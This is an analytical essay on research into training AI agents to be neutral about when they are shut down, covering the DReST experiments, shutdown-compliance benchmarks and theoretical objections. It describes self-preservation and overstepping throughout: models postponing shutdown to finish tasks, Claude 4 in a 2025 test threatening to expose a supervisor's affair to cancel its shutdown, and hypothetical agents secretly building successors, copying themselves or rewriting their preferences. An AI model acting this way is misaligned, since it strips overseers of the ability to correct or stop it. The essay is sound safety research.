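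When models had no way to check shutdown requests, those that readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones. This gives some support to Thornley's worry about complexity, because developers who want agents to honour requests must also teach them whose requests count. The signature check seems to make that much easier, though.

Checking that a shutdown request is genuine doesn't prevent every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed this. The most common explanation there, at 26%, was that the task came first. In one test on SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K3 verified the request but postponed shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished fix. Warning the model that it had nearly used up its budget sometimes led it to work faster instead of stopping.

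Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets when the request said that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if models keep going mainly to finish their work, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because they may not be the real reasons and another model sorted them into categories. Some failures were mistakes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

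### Preventing the request

Biyani and colleagues, including Thornley, acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant in these tests.

There is less evidence about agents preventing their own shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the scenario was invented, the experiment shows that a model can behave this way but not how often it would in ordinary use.

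*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses more ordinary workplace tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that usually breaks the rules. Some shortcuts involve interfering with shutdown or maintenance controls, while others involve actions such as taking another team's budget. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. This rate covers all the shortcuts, so it doesn't measure how often models interfere with shutdown. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

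The goals in these tests also come from the prompt, whereas neutrality is meant to protect people from an agent that acquired the wrong goals in training. Such an agent may not put a shutdown request ahead of its own goals, even though today's models put one ahead of a coding task. An agent might also comply because it recognizes a test. When Biyani and colleagues asked other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, so this doubt applies less to its results.

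High compliance therefore doesn't settle whether neutrality is needed, and neither does the remaining resistance, because clearer instructions and a way to verify requests remove most of it in most models. Cullen and colleagues, who are developing neutrality training, agree that today's agents are too weak to be an immediate threat and base their case on future agents.

Biyani and colleagues suggest two more informative tests. One would use models deliberately trained to have harmful goals, and the other would let models influence whether anyone sends a shutdown request. If models with harmful goals still stopped when asked and did not try to prevent the request, there would be much less need for a fallback such as neutrality.

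## Does trained neutrality carry over to new situations?

A fallback against misaligned agents has to work in situations that did not come up in training. Developers can reward an agent for choosing at random between a short run and a long one, but they also need it to leave its shutdown button alone if it later finds a new way to interfere. Experimenters first trained and tested agents in the same small grid, then tested neural networks in unfamiliar grids. Most recently, they have tested whether language models that learned to choose at random between run lengths will also refuse to give something up for a longer run.

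### Agents that stay in one grid

Thornley and colleagues ran the earliest experiments on the coin robot's grid and published them in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with the plain coin reward, each for 131,072 mini-episodes. The agents are *tabular*, meaning each one keeps a table of move probabilities with a separate entry for every situation it can observe.

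| Reward | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coin reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

A NEUTRALITY of 0.199 corresponds to picking the same length about 97% of the time, and 0.9945 to a split of roughly 54 to 46 between two lengths. The DReST agents took the coin worth 3 when they pressed the delay button and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each run trains an agent to collect coins and to be neutral at the same time.

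In the test without division by the best achievable score, one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth from 0.01 to 100. NEUTRALITY stayed above the lenient threshold of 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. Developers who misjudge the best achievable score by a factor of up to ten could therefore still get agents that vary their choice. For larger errors, Thornley and colleagues suggest lowering λ.

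These results confirm that the reward function works as the proof predicts. They can't show whether neutrality carries over to new situations, because a tabular agent has no entries for a grid it wasn't trained on.

### Neural networks in unfamiliar grids

Cullen and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and trained it in 976 grids of up to five by five cells. They used 96 other grids to choose their settings and kept 200 more for a single final test. The agents never trained in a test grid or in a rotated or mirrored copy of one. Since each large layout appears in eight rotated and mirrored versions, the 200 test grids amount to about 25 distinct layouts.

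The researchers trained agents with two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, which both rely on a critic. Thornley and colleagues mention that agents trained with A2C had learned to resist shutdown in a 2017 grid experiment by Leike and colleagues. The researchers trained each kind of agent for 100 million steps, in series of 32 mini-episodes, and repeated the training five times from different random starting points. The table shows average scores in the test grids.

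| Agent | NEUTRALITY | USEFULNESS |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, plain coin reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, plain coin reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents clearly still vary their run length in new grids, but less fully than the tabular agents do. Thorstad's summary that DReST agents reach near-optimal scores in grids fits the tabular results better than these. An agent would average about 0.75 if it chose one length 79% of the time in every grid, or if it chose evenly in three-quarters of the grids and always chose the same length in the rest. In the second case, it would violate POST in one grid out of four. The averages alone can't distinguish these cases.

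On the test grids, the DReST agents overtook the ordinary agents in USEFULNESS within 10 million steps and finished 11% ahead with PPO and 17% ahead with A2C. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who had worried that DReST would slow learning by making agents replay each grid 32 times. The ordinary agents still did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from *overfitting*, which means learning the details of the training grids instead of a general skill. Other training methods that add randomness are known to prevent overfitting.

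They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and their comparison can't confirm it because the two groups of agents differed in more than randomness. DReST also divides each coin's value by the best achievable total, so every grid and length has a similar influence on training. Under the plain reward, grids with valuable coins have the most influence. The USEFULNESS score may also favour agents that often take short runs, because short runs have fewer moves to get wrong. To separate these explanations, one could train agents with the division but without the repetition penalty, and compare all the agents on short and long runs separately.

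### Written choices about coins

Future agents are more likely to be language models than coin-collecting agents, so the researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models. Their first attempt, from April 2026, used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They trained it with a method related to REINFORCE that generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others.

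All 400 training prompts described a grid with two coins and a delay button. The 1,000 test prompts were similar but used coin values from 30 to 55 instead of 1 to 25. The DReST model scored 0.966 on NEUTRALITY, while a model trained on the same prompts with a conventional reward scored 0. Both models collected the best coin for their chosen length every time. This is a mild test of generalization, since only the numbers and the order of the options varied.

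Cullen and colleagues then gave both models 100 prompts in which the model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the expected reward and reduced the overseer's control, while declining gave a higher reward at each run length. The conventionally trained model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time.

That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to pick at random whenever a prompt mentions run length would also score about 47%. A neutral agent would decline every time, because influencing the overseer lowers its reward at each run length.

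### Paying for a longer run

Later versions of the paper test this directly. A model must decide whether to take an action that makes shutdown more likely to come later but lowers the model's score whenever shutdown comes. One prompt in the newest version, from October 2026, has the following scores. The probabilities follow from the prompt's expected scores.

| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
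|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 | 10 | 35% | 5.45 |
| Take the action | 1 | 8 | 70% | 5.90 |

A model that maximizes its expected score takes the action. A neutral model declines, because the action loses it two points at either length. In training, the outcome of every option was certain, so a model that declines has applied what it learned to a new kind of decision. Thornley's argument predicts this step from POST to Neutrality.

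For the October version, the researchers fine-tuned four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The 2,048 training prompts covered 40 kinds of task, and most were built like the one about the economist's dataset. The researchers also trained other copies of each model on the same prompts with a conventional reward, equal to one-tenth of the task score. They trained five copies of each model in each way.

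The researchers first checked whether the models still chose at random between lengths in six kinds of task not used in training. NEUTRALITY was 0.880 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.798 for Qwen3-14B, 0.759 for Gemma and 0.648 for Granite. With only eight answers per prompt, even a perfectly random model would score about 0.90. The conventionally trained models scored 0.06 or less. All the trained models almost always chose the better work for their chosen length.

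The test with costly actions used 500 prompts. DReST had the largest effect where the action raised the expected score only a little, so the researchers wrote another 300 prompts where the gain was between 0.25 and 0.6 points. The table shows how often the models took the action.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Conventional reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, main test | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
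| Qwen3-14B, small gains | 62.1% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, small gains | 69.5% | 75.7% | 48.3% |

On the main test, DReST models took the action less often than conventionally trained models. The difference was 20 percentage points for Granite, 19 for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, and 5 for Gemma, and it was statistically significant for every model. When the gains were small, the difference was between 17 and 27 points.

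So the training carries over to some extent. But a neutral model would never take the action, and Qwen3-14B still took it in about two-thirds of its answers on the main test.

A more serious problem for the theory is that these models were more willing to give something up to run longer when running longer was worth more. The size of the gain shouldn't matter to a neutral agent. The models behave like agents that still prefer the longer run but have become somewhat less willing to make sacrifices for it. A dangerous agent might gain far more than half a point out of ten by staying on.

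The four models also give little sign that choosing more randomly between lengths leads to fewer costly actions. Granite had the lowest NEUTRALITY and the largest fall on the main test, while Gemma chose more randomly than Granite and barely changed. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and on one test up to 12.3% of a trained Granite model's answers hit the length limit before reaching a decision. Even so, if POST produced Neutrality in these models, those that chose more randomly should tend to take fewer costly actions.

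### Why the figures changed

The version of July 2026 gave a more encouraging picture. It covered two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared each with itself before fine-tuning.

| Version | Model | Compared with | Comparison model | DReST model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Llama-3.2-3B | Conventional fine-tuning | 91% | 47% |
| July | Qwen3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 62% | 30% |
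| July | Llama-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | 42% | 23% |
| October | Qwen3-14B | Conventional fine-tuning | 87% | 68% |

The July figures are average probabilities, which the researchers read directly from the model's internal scores for each labelled option. They also measured the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice, which fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen3-8B and from 53% to zero for Llama. The Qwen model still gave the action a 30% chance on average. The share doesn't reflect this because a prompt drops out of the count as soon as the probability falls below one half.

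In October the researchers reported that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their earlier results. Language models often favour an answer because of where it appears in a list, and fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken this bias. If the safe answer tends to appear in the favoured position, the model looks more neutral than it is. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with larger models, let them reason before answering, and asked each question with the options in different orders.

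They also checked whether the randomness in the new results came from the order of the options. When they compared answers given in a single order with answers split between two orders, NEUTRALITY differed by at most 0.04 for three of the models and 0.06 for Granite. So nearly all of the random choice in the October results came from something other than option order. Because the researchers changed the models, the prompts and the way of answering together, we can't tell how much of the earlier effect came from option order alone.

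Fine-tuning of any kind adapts a model to the format of the prompts, and it may make the model more sensitive to scores. If a model trained with DReST resists shutdown less than the untuned model, the cause might be the DReST reward or these general effects of fine-tuning. Training a second copy on the same prompts with an ordinary reward removes this ambiguity, since the two copies differ only in the reward.

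In the October results, DReST looks better when compared with conventional training than with the original model. The original Qwen3-14B was willing to give something up for a later shutdown 80.5% of the time, and conventional training raised this to 87.0%. With DReST, the rate is about 19 percentage points lower than with conventional training, but only about 13 points lower than in the original model. The 19-point difference is relevant to a company that is going to train its agents on such tasks anyway, while the 13-point difference is relevant to one that wants to know whether DReST will make a finished model safer.

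### Neutrality, caution or noise?

A model might take the costly action less often for reasons other than neutrality. It might avoid anything that affects shutdown, or answer more randomly. The researchers wrote control prompts to rule out these explanations.

In July, the controls revealed one such case. When influencing shutdown would have raised the score at every run length, a neutral agent should have done it. The DReST version of Qwen3-8B favoured doing so, but the DReST version of Llama tended to avoid it. Llama also tended to avoid influencing shutdown when doing so would not have lowered the score. Its low rate on the main test may therefore have come from a general avoidance of the action, although option order could have affected this result too. General avoidance is close to the trained aversion to tampering that Thornley worries will fail when an agent has more to gain.

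None of the four models in the October version showed this problem. The table gives the share of answers in which models took the action. The control results cover all four models, while the main test results cover only Qwen3-14B.

| Effect of the action | Neutral agent should | Conventional reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower score at each length, higher expected score (main test) | Decline | 87.0% | 67.7% |
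| Higher score at one or both lengths, lower at neither | Take it | 99–100% | 95–100% |
| Lower score at each length, lower expected score | Decline | 2–6% | 3–8% |
| Lower score at each length, earlier shutdown more likely | Decline | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–2.4% |

An agent that maximized its expected score would also do well on the three controls, as the conventionally trained models did. Good results on these controls are evidence that DReST left the models' judgement intact, but only the main test and the version with small gains can distinguish a neutral model from an ordinary one.

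The controls are better evidence on whether noise explains the drop. For randomness alone to lower Qwen3-14B's rate from 87% to about 68%, a coin toss would have to replace roughly half of its decisions. That would also lower the rate for beneficial actions to about 74% and raise the rate for pointless ones to about 28%, but neither happened. The researchers also made the untrained Qwen3-14B more random by changing the setting that controls how freely it picks its words. Its rates moved by at most about two points before its answers started to become unreadable.

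That rules out general noise but not a narrower kind. DReST rewards a model for choosing at random between run lengths, so a model might have learned to choose at random whenever one option offers a better score and the other a longer run. It would still answer the controls correctly, because each control has one plainly better option. But the rate at which it gives up score for a longer run would move towards 50%, as the DReST models' rates did.

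A rate well below 50% would be evidence that the models had learned to refuse costly actions, not just to be undecided about them. With small gains, the rates were 44.6% for Qwen3-14B and 48.3% for Granite, only slightly below half. The July models had lower rates, 30% and 23%, but option order may have distorted those results. The evidence that these models learned to refuse is therefore weak.

### What the tests leave out

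All of these models answered questions about hypothetical shutdowns. Each prompt lists the possible shutdown times and, in cases where the action carries a penalty, also gives the odds and the score for each outcome. An agent doing real work would have to notice for itself that an action affects when people will shut it down. A model that declines to "take the action" in a questionnaire might still copy its files to a second server during a coding task, without connecting this to its training about run lengths.

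The prompts also involve a single decision, so the models had no chance to prepare for shutdown over many steps. The models had no reason to hide what they wanted, and the only goal at stake was the task score in the prompt. An agent with harmful goals of its own might respond differently to the training. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making such an agent robustly neutral could be as hard as giving it the right goals. They plan to compare neutrality with other safety conditions on this point, and to test DReST on agents that operate computers, browse websites and work at a command line.

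Most of the evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Thornley, Roman, Ziakas and Thomson all worked on both DReST papers, and Thorstad's discussion is an outside summary, not a replication. The group has published its code, and the October correction gives others good reason to run it, because an ordinary problem with the order of the options had affected the results for months.

### An experiment that could settle it

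The main disagreement is whether neutrality is easier to instil reliably than a direct aversion to resisting shutdown. Researchers could test this by deliberately training a harmful goal into a capable model and making three copies. They would then train one copy with DReST, another with penalties for resisting shutdown in a range of situations, and the third with only ordinary task rewards.

All three would then do long tasks in a working computer environment, where they could resist shutdown in ways that had not appeared in training. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the environment, where an agent can find and tamper with it. The test would need varied environments, because an agent's behaviour in one does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with shutdown requests about 13 times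 as often on command-line tasks as on software repairs.

The researchers would keep the sacrifice required to resist shutdown small and fixed, while raising the gain for staying on from trivial to enormous. If Thornley is right, the penalized copy will resist more often as the gain grows, while the DReST copy will rarely resist at any level. If both copies resist more as the gain grows, DReST has only somewhat weakened the agent's preference for staying on, as the October results seem to suggest for small models. And if the DReST copy resists at least as often as the penalized one when the gain is large, neutrality would fail in the case for which Thornley proposes it as a fallback.

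## Would a neutral agent that plans ahead still resist shutdown?

Suppose training produces an agent that never gives anything up to change when people shut it down. The proof that this agent allows shutdown still assumes that resisting would leave it worse off for at least one possible run length and better off for none. An agent that plans several steps ahead may find situations where that assumption is false. It might block the off switch while doing its work, build helpers that aren't neutral, arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown, or change its own preferences.

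### The factory on top of the button

Thornley gives the exception of a paperclip maker whose factory happens to cover the only shutdown button. The agent puts all its resources into paperclips, so no other plan would give it more paperclips, however long it runs. It sacrifices nothing by building there, so Neutrality doesn't rule it out.

Thornley replies that the agent isn't trying to stay on. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone. Developers can therefore install several separate shutdown switches, which the agent is very unlikely to block all at once by accident. If each of five switches has a 10% chance of being blocked by accident, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. But this figure assumes that the accidents are unrelated. An agent that takes over a computer network to speed up its work might disable every switch that relies on the network.

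The agent also won't move the factory a metre to the left so that it doesn't block the button if doing so means making one fewer paperclip, just as it wouldn't spend resources to repair a broken button.

A reader of Thornley's earlier online essay raised a subtler case. A very persuasive agent could often finish a sentence in two ways that help its task equally, one of which leaves the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. By choosing that ending over many sentences, the agent might talk the user out of ever pressing the button. Thornley answered that a neutral agent has no preference between the two endings, so it would choose at random and wouldn't reliably delay shutdown.

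That works for exact ties, but a user who trusts the agent may also give it more access and interrupt it less, which helps the agent however long it runs. Another reader argued that tricking people or hiding things from them will often be useful to an agent and will prevent shutdown as a side effect. This objection seems right, because neutrality removes only one motive for deceiving people.

### Helpers that aren't neutral

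Soares and colleagues' original conditions, which Thorstad restates, include preserving people's ability to shut the system down as it evolves. A neutral agent might threaten that ability by building other agents to help with its work. Thornley acknowledges the concern that these helpers might resist shutdown, and credits it to Soares and colleagues and to Hudson.

His main reply is that the agent would probably copy itself, which would make the helper neutral too. If the agent instead trained a different kind of helper, it would face its own alignment problem, because it couldn't be sure the helper would share its preferences.

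However, each copy is neutral only about its own shutdown. Suppose a paperclip maker cares about all the paperclips in the world, and its copy has a separate off switch. Keeping the copy running means more paperclips however long the original runs, so the original may use resources to protect the copy, and the copy may do the same for the original. A single shutdown signal for all copies would remove this reason to protect each other, because neither could keep the other running without also keeping itself running. Thornley wrote in the earlier essay that he hadn't yet given much thought to how such agents would interact.

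He also expects a neutral agent to build its helpers openly, since it won't give up anything for secrecy just to avoid an early shutdown. But secrecy can have other benefits. A reader of the essay imagined a paperclip maker that builds a successor to carry on after its own shutdown. If people learn about the successor, they will fight it. Suppose the paperclip totals, including those the successor makes later, are as follows.

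| | Paperclips if people shut the agent down before the successor is ready | Paperclips if they shut it down afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Build openly | 5 | 25 |
| Build secretly | 4 | 104 |

Each option is better at one length and worse at the other, so Neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. Under Neutrality+, the agent adds up the totals and prefers secrecy by 108 to 30, if a paperclip counts equally at both lengths. It gives up some paperclips for secrecy to protect its successor, not to prolong its own run.

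Thornley answered that if the agent builds openly and people don't stop it, this suggests they are willing to cooperate, so the agent should expect less resistance. With these numbers, that evidence would have to raise the 25 to more than 103. The reader was unsure why people would hold back in such an unlikely situation, but described the example as a worst case rather than a prediction.

A better remedy might be an agent that doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown. Whether its helpers resist shutdown makes a difference only once people want to switch everything off. By then the agent expects to be shut down soon itself, so it would gain little by making its helpers resist. But developers would have to train this indifference as well as neutrality.

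Thornley thinks neutrality makes such extra training easier. Suppose developers try to train an agent to repair its shutdown button, which has ten crucial wires, but the agent learns an impulse that is fully satisfied once it connects nine of them. An ordinary agent has a strong reason to stop at nine, because a working button makes an early shutdown more likely. A neutral agent doesn't have that reason, but it would still stop at nine if the tenth wire took extra effort, so the developers would need to notice and correct the mistake.

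### When survival would be good news

In the paperclip example that supports the case for neutrality, the agent makes one fewer paperclip if it resists shutdown, for each length of time it might run. Thornley also considers a variation, following suggestions from Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt, in which the agent is unsure how powerful it is. If it resisted and was still running afterwards, it would have evidence that it is powerful, and a powerful agent could make 10 paperclips at the second timestep instead of 2.

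| | Total if the run lasts one timestep | Total if the run lasts two timesteps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 4 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 10 (probability 0.9) | 10 |

Allowing shutdown is better if the run is short, and resisting is better if it is long. Thornley concludes that Neutrality doesn't determine which option the agent chooses, and that a neutral agent may resist. Neutrality+, which he needs to make agents useful, does determine the choice. If a paperclip counts equally in short and long runs, resisting has the larger total across the two, so the agent resists.

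Thornley doubts that such cases will cause much trouble in practice. An agent that allows shutdown and finds itself still running also learns something good, that people seem willing to let it pursue its goals. He expects this to matter more than evidence of power, since agents will probably be less certain about people than about themselves. That is a guess, and the effect would have to be large. In the table, it would have to raise the total for allowing shutdown from 3 to more than 9.

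His best reply is that the agent would resist only feebly, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. In his more realistic version, a determined attempt gives a 90% chance of a long run with 10 paperclips, while a feeble one gives a 10.01% chance of a long run with 11. Both give nothing if the run is short. A neutral agent ignores the odds of a long run, so it always prefers the feeble attempt for its extra paperclip. That attempt makes a long run only 0.01 percentage points more likely than allowing shutdown would.

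So the agent may resist, but too weakly to prevent shutdown. This argument is convincing as long as attempts that take little effort are ineffective. An agent that can copy itself to another server with a single command might avoid shutdown with very little effort.

Thornley adds that an agent learns less from surviving as it comes to know more about its own power and about people, while the effort of resisting shutdown remains a reason not to resist. But people may most need a working off switch when an agent is new or its situation is unfamiliar, and the agent could then learn a lot from surviving.

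Thornley's last reply is that people can strengthen the deterrents against resistance, but the weak ones that work in the original example may not be enough here. Under Neutrality+, the agent would have to lose more than 3 additional paperclips at each length by resisting to be deterred. If the long run yielded 1,000 paperclips instead of 10, the additional loss would have to exceed 498. So the deterrent has to grow with what the agent stands to gain, which neutrality was meant to avoid.

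The reader who imagined the secret successor also worried more broadly that a neutral agent's choices can depend on what it expects in very unlikely situations that training would never include, such as people seeing it do something terrible and leaving it on anyway. Thornley replied that agents that maximize expected utility also have to consider unlikely possibilities, and that either kind of agent can use rules of thumb. But when an agent maximizes expected utility, its mistakes about a one-in-a-million possibility barely affect its choices. Under Neutrality+, such mistakes can matter as much as mistakes about a likely possibility, unless developers have set the scale so that long runs of that kind count for less.

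### Acting before the news arrives

A neutral agent can also have a reason to interfere with shutdown before it learns something important. Soares and colleagues called this problem *managing the news*, and Thornley adapts one of their examples.

An agent that makes money for its user is about to see a coin toss. It will earn $2 over two timesteps either way. If the coin lands tails, the agent will run for a third timestep and earn nothing more. If the coin lands heads, the agent could earn another $3 at the third timestep, but there is an 80% chance that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads, cutting the chance of shutdown to 20%.

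Without the robot, there is a 60% chance of a long run (50% from tails and 10% from heads). One long run in six therefore earns $5 and the rest earn $2, for an average of $2.50. With the robot, there is a 90% chance of a long run (50% from tails and 40% from heads), so the average rises to $3.33. A short run earns $2 in either case. The average for long runs rises because a larger share of them follow heads and earn $5, even though the robot doesn't change what a long run earns after heads or after tails.

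Building the robot is therefore just as good if the run is short and better if it is long, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it, whereas it only allowed the uncertain paperclip maker to resist.

However, the agent must act before the toss. Suppose it hasn't built a robot and the coin lands heads. From then on, it can earn $1 if the run is short and $4 if it is long. If resisting takes $1 worth of effort, those amounts fall to $0 and $3, so the agent doesn't resist. Every possible long run is now a profitable one, so resisting can't raise the average for long runs. To manage the news, the agent needs a binding commitment, such as a robot that will carry out the plan after the agent has stopped wanting to.

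The problem first arose for utility indifference, where the compensation makes the agent's expected score equal to what it would expect from its work if nobody pressed the button. Suppose the work will be worth 20 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the toss doesn't affect whether anyone presses the button, the agent's expected score is 10. But if the agent arranges for someone to press the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the work is worth 20, so the agent's expected score rises to 20 even though it gets no more done.

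In the earlier essay, Thornley argues that utility indifference faces a dilemma, because the feature that stops an agent from resisting shutdown also compels it to manage the news. Neutrality doesn't compel the agent to do this if building the robot uses resources. Under Neutrality+, though, the amount of resources matters.

| | Average if the run lasts two timesteps | Average if the run lasts three timesteps | Sum |
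|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | $2.00 | $2.50 | **$4.50** |
| Build for free | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Build for $0.25 | $1.75 | $3.08 | $4.83 |
| Build for $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. If the prize after heads were $300 instead of $3, the agent would build the robot if it cost less than about $42. So developers can discourage the agent from making commitments by making them costly, but the cost has to rise with the stakes.

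Thornley also expects people to catch most attempts, because a neutral agent won't pay extra for secrecy to avoid an early shutdown. In his example, building a robot secretly costs $1 and carries a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, while building it openly costs 50 cents and carries a 99% chance. The agent ignores those odds and builds it openly because it's cheaper. This reply is strong when secrecy costs extra and people respond only by shutting the agent down. If they would also dismantle the robot, secrecy might be worth paying for, as it was for the agent with a successor.

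When a commitment takes little effort and is hard to see, Thornley expects the agent to choose a fairly harmless one: shutting itself down immediately unless the news is extremely good. The coin example supports this. If the agent arranges to shut down after two timesteps whenever the coin lands tails, short runs still earn $2, but every long run earns $5. That is better than building the robot, and building the robot as well would gain nothing. If the arrangement sometimes failed, adding the robot would gain the agent a little, but probably less than the robot cost.

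This reply largely succeeds in showing that the agent won't resist shutdown, but an agent that shuts itself down whenever its prospects look ordinary wouldn't be very useful.

### Trading on gaps in preference

Even if a neutral agent starts out harmless, it might not stay neutral. Its neutrality comes from gaps in its preferences, and a trader might exploit these with a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent is willing to make one by one but that leave it worse off overall. A customer has this kind of gap if they would pay a dollar to get mint ice cream with chocolate chips instead of plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

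1. She has mint with chips, and a trader offers her pistachio for it. She has no preference, so she swaps half the time.
2. If she now has pistachio, he offers her plain mint for it. Again she swaps half the time.
3. If she now has plain mint, he offers to replace it with mint with chips for a dollar. She accepts.

She has a one-in-four chance of making all three trades, which would leave her with the ice cream she started with and a dollar less. The trader can then offer her the same trades again.

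Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, and John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, are among those who expect capable agents to avoid such losses by completing their preferences. A neutral agent that did this would come to prefer some long runs to some short ones, so it would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

Three papers dispute this argument: *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) and *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (Adam Bales, 2023). Thornley and Petersen hold that an agent can keep its gaps and still follow a policy that protects it from such losses. One way is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The customer could resolve never to accept anything worse than an option she has already given up. Once she swaps mint with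 chips for pistachio, she refuses plain mint, and the trades stop. Sticking to the plan never requires her to act against a preference, because she has none between pistachio and plain mint.

So gaps don't have to lead to losses. But Thornley acknowledges that an agent following such a policy acts more and more as if it had filled the gaps. Suppose the coin robot gives up a long run worth 3 for a short run worth 2. Under the customer's rule, it must now refuse a long run worth 2, so it acts as if it prefers the short run. After enough varied choices, it would behave like an agent with complete preferences. He also points out that agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, since losing them would make their goals harder to achieve, but this reason doesn't seem to apply to gaps.

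Thornley suggests that a neutral agent may stay neutral. Filling the gaps in its preferences would probably take resources, and a preference between runs of different lengths wouldn't help it do better at any particular length, so it has no reason to spend resources on forming one. He also expects the agent's options outside training to be same-length lotteries, so it would rarely face a money pump of this kind there.

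Together, these replies make it unlikely that a neutral agent would deliberately complete its preferences to escape a money pump. They give less assurance about changes the agent doesn't choose, such as those from later training for another purpose.

### Choosing a length and then defending it

Another reader of the essay argued that the training itself might produce an agent that plans around a fixed length. The reward for varying run lengths doesn't require the agent to stay neutral throughout a run. It could pick a length at random at the start, then plan carefully for a run of that length. If someone later threatened to disrupt the plan, the agent would have a reason to stop them, and the reader suggested it might even kill them.

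Thornley accepted the point, since settling the length early helps the agent plan, just as free information usually helps someone make a decision. He replied that developers could detect the problem by checking, at each step, how the network's final layer divides its activation among the available actions. An agent that divides it evenly at the start and then strongly favours one length has already chosen. Developers could also train the network directly to give equal activation to "Yes" and "No" whenever the agent has to choose between lengths.

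This would be practical if the agent chose its run length by answering a question on a screen. In a long real task, the choice might be spread over hundreds of ordinary actions, with no single step at which to check for an even split. The example shows how an agent could earn full reward in training without being neutral. It doesn't refute the proof about neutral agents, because an agent that defends its chosen length isn't neutral.

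### A reason to rewrite its own preferences

Managing the news involves a second departure from standard decision theory, besides incomplete preferences. A rule called *Independence* requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and a third option Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Thornley uses the following lotteries to show that neutral agents break this rule.

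| Lottery | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1 (80% chance) | $6 (20% chance) |
| Y | $1 (20% chance) | $5 (80% chance) |
| Z | Not possible | $1 (certain) |

A neutral agent prefers X to Y, because X is equally good if the run is short and better if it is long. But a long run earns $1.83 on average if a fair coin decides between X and Z, and $2.78 if the coin decides between Y and Z. A short run earns $1 either way, so the agent prefers the toss that includes Y. As in the robot case, a larger share of the long runs are profitable when Y is included.

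Breaking the rule isn't necessarily a mistake, and Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject Independence. But breaking it exposes the agent to another money pump. A trader can charge the agent a little to exchange the toss between X and Z for the one between Y and Z. If the coin gives the agent Y, the trader can charge it again to exchange Y for X. The agent ends up with X or Z, as it would have without trading, but with less money.

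An agent that foresaw this might change its preferences so that it preferred Y to X. Y gives a much better chance of running for a long time, so if resisting shutdown led to Y and allowing it led to X, the agent would then resist.

Resolute choice doesn't help developers here. It would stop the pump by making the agent keep Y after the toss, even though the agent would by then prefer X, and keeping Y could mean resisting shutdown. Developers would need an agent that sticks to its plans when it has no preference either way but abandons them when it has one.

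Thornley replies that an agent would probably find it difficult and resource-intensive to rewrite its own preferences, and that people can make it more so. He adds that a neutral agent would use whichever method took the fewest resources, which people would probably notice, and that its best rewrite would be close to a commitment to shut down immediately unless the news was extremely good. He gives the same replies about the robot, and they have the same weakness. They hold best when self-modification takes a lot of resources, and an agent with access to its own weights and training code might need very few.

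## Can the training keep survival from being valued?

Even if training removes an agent's reason to stay on, the agent could regain one by rewriting its own preferences. Training might also fail to remove that reason, because the agent learned to value survival as a means to its goals or as an end in itself. Whether this failure matters depends on the kind of survival the agent values.

### A robot that waits for traffic

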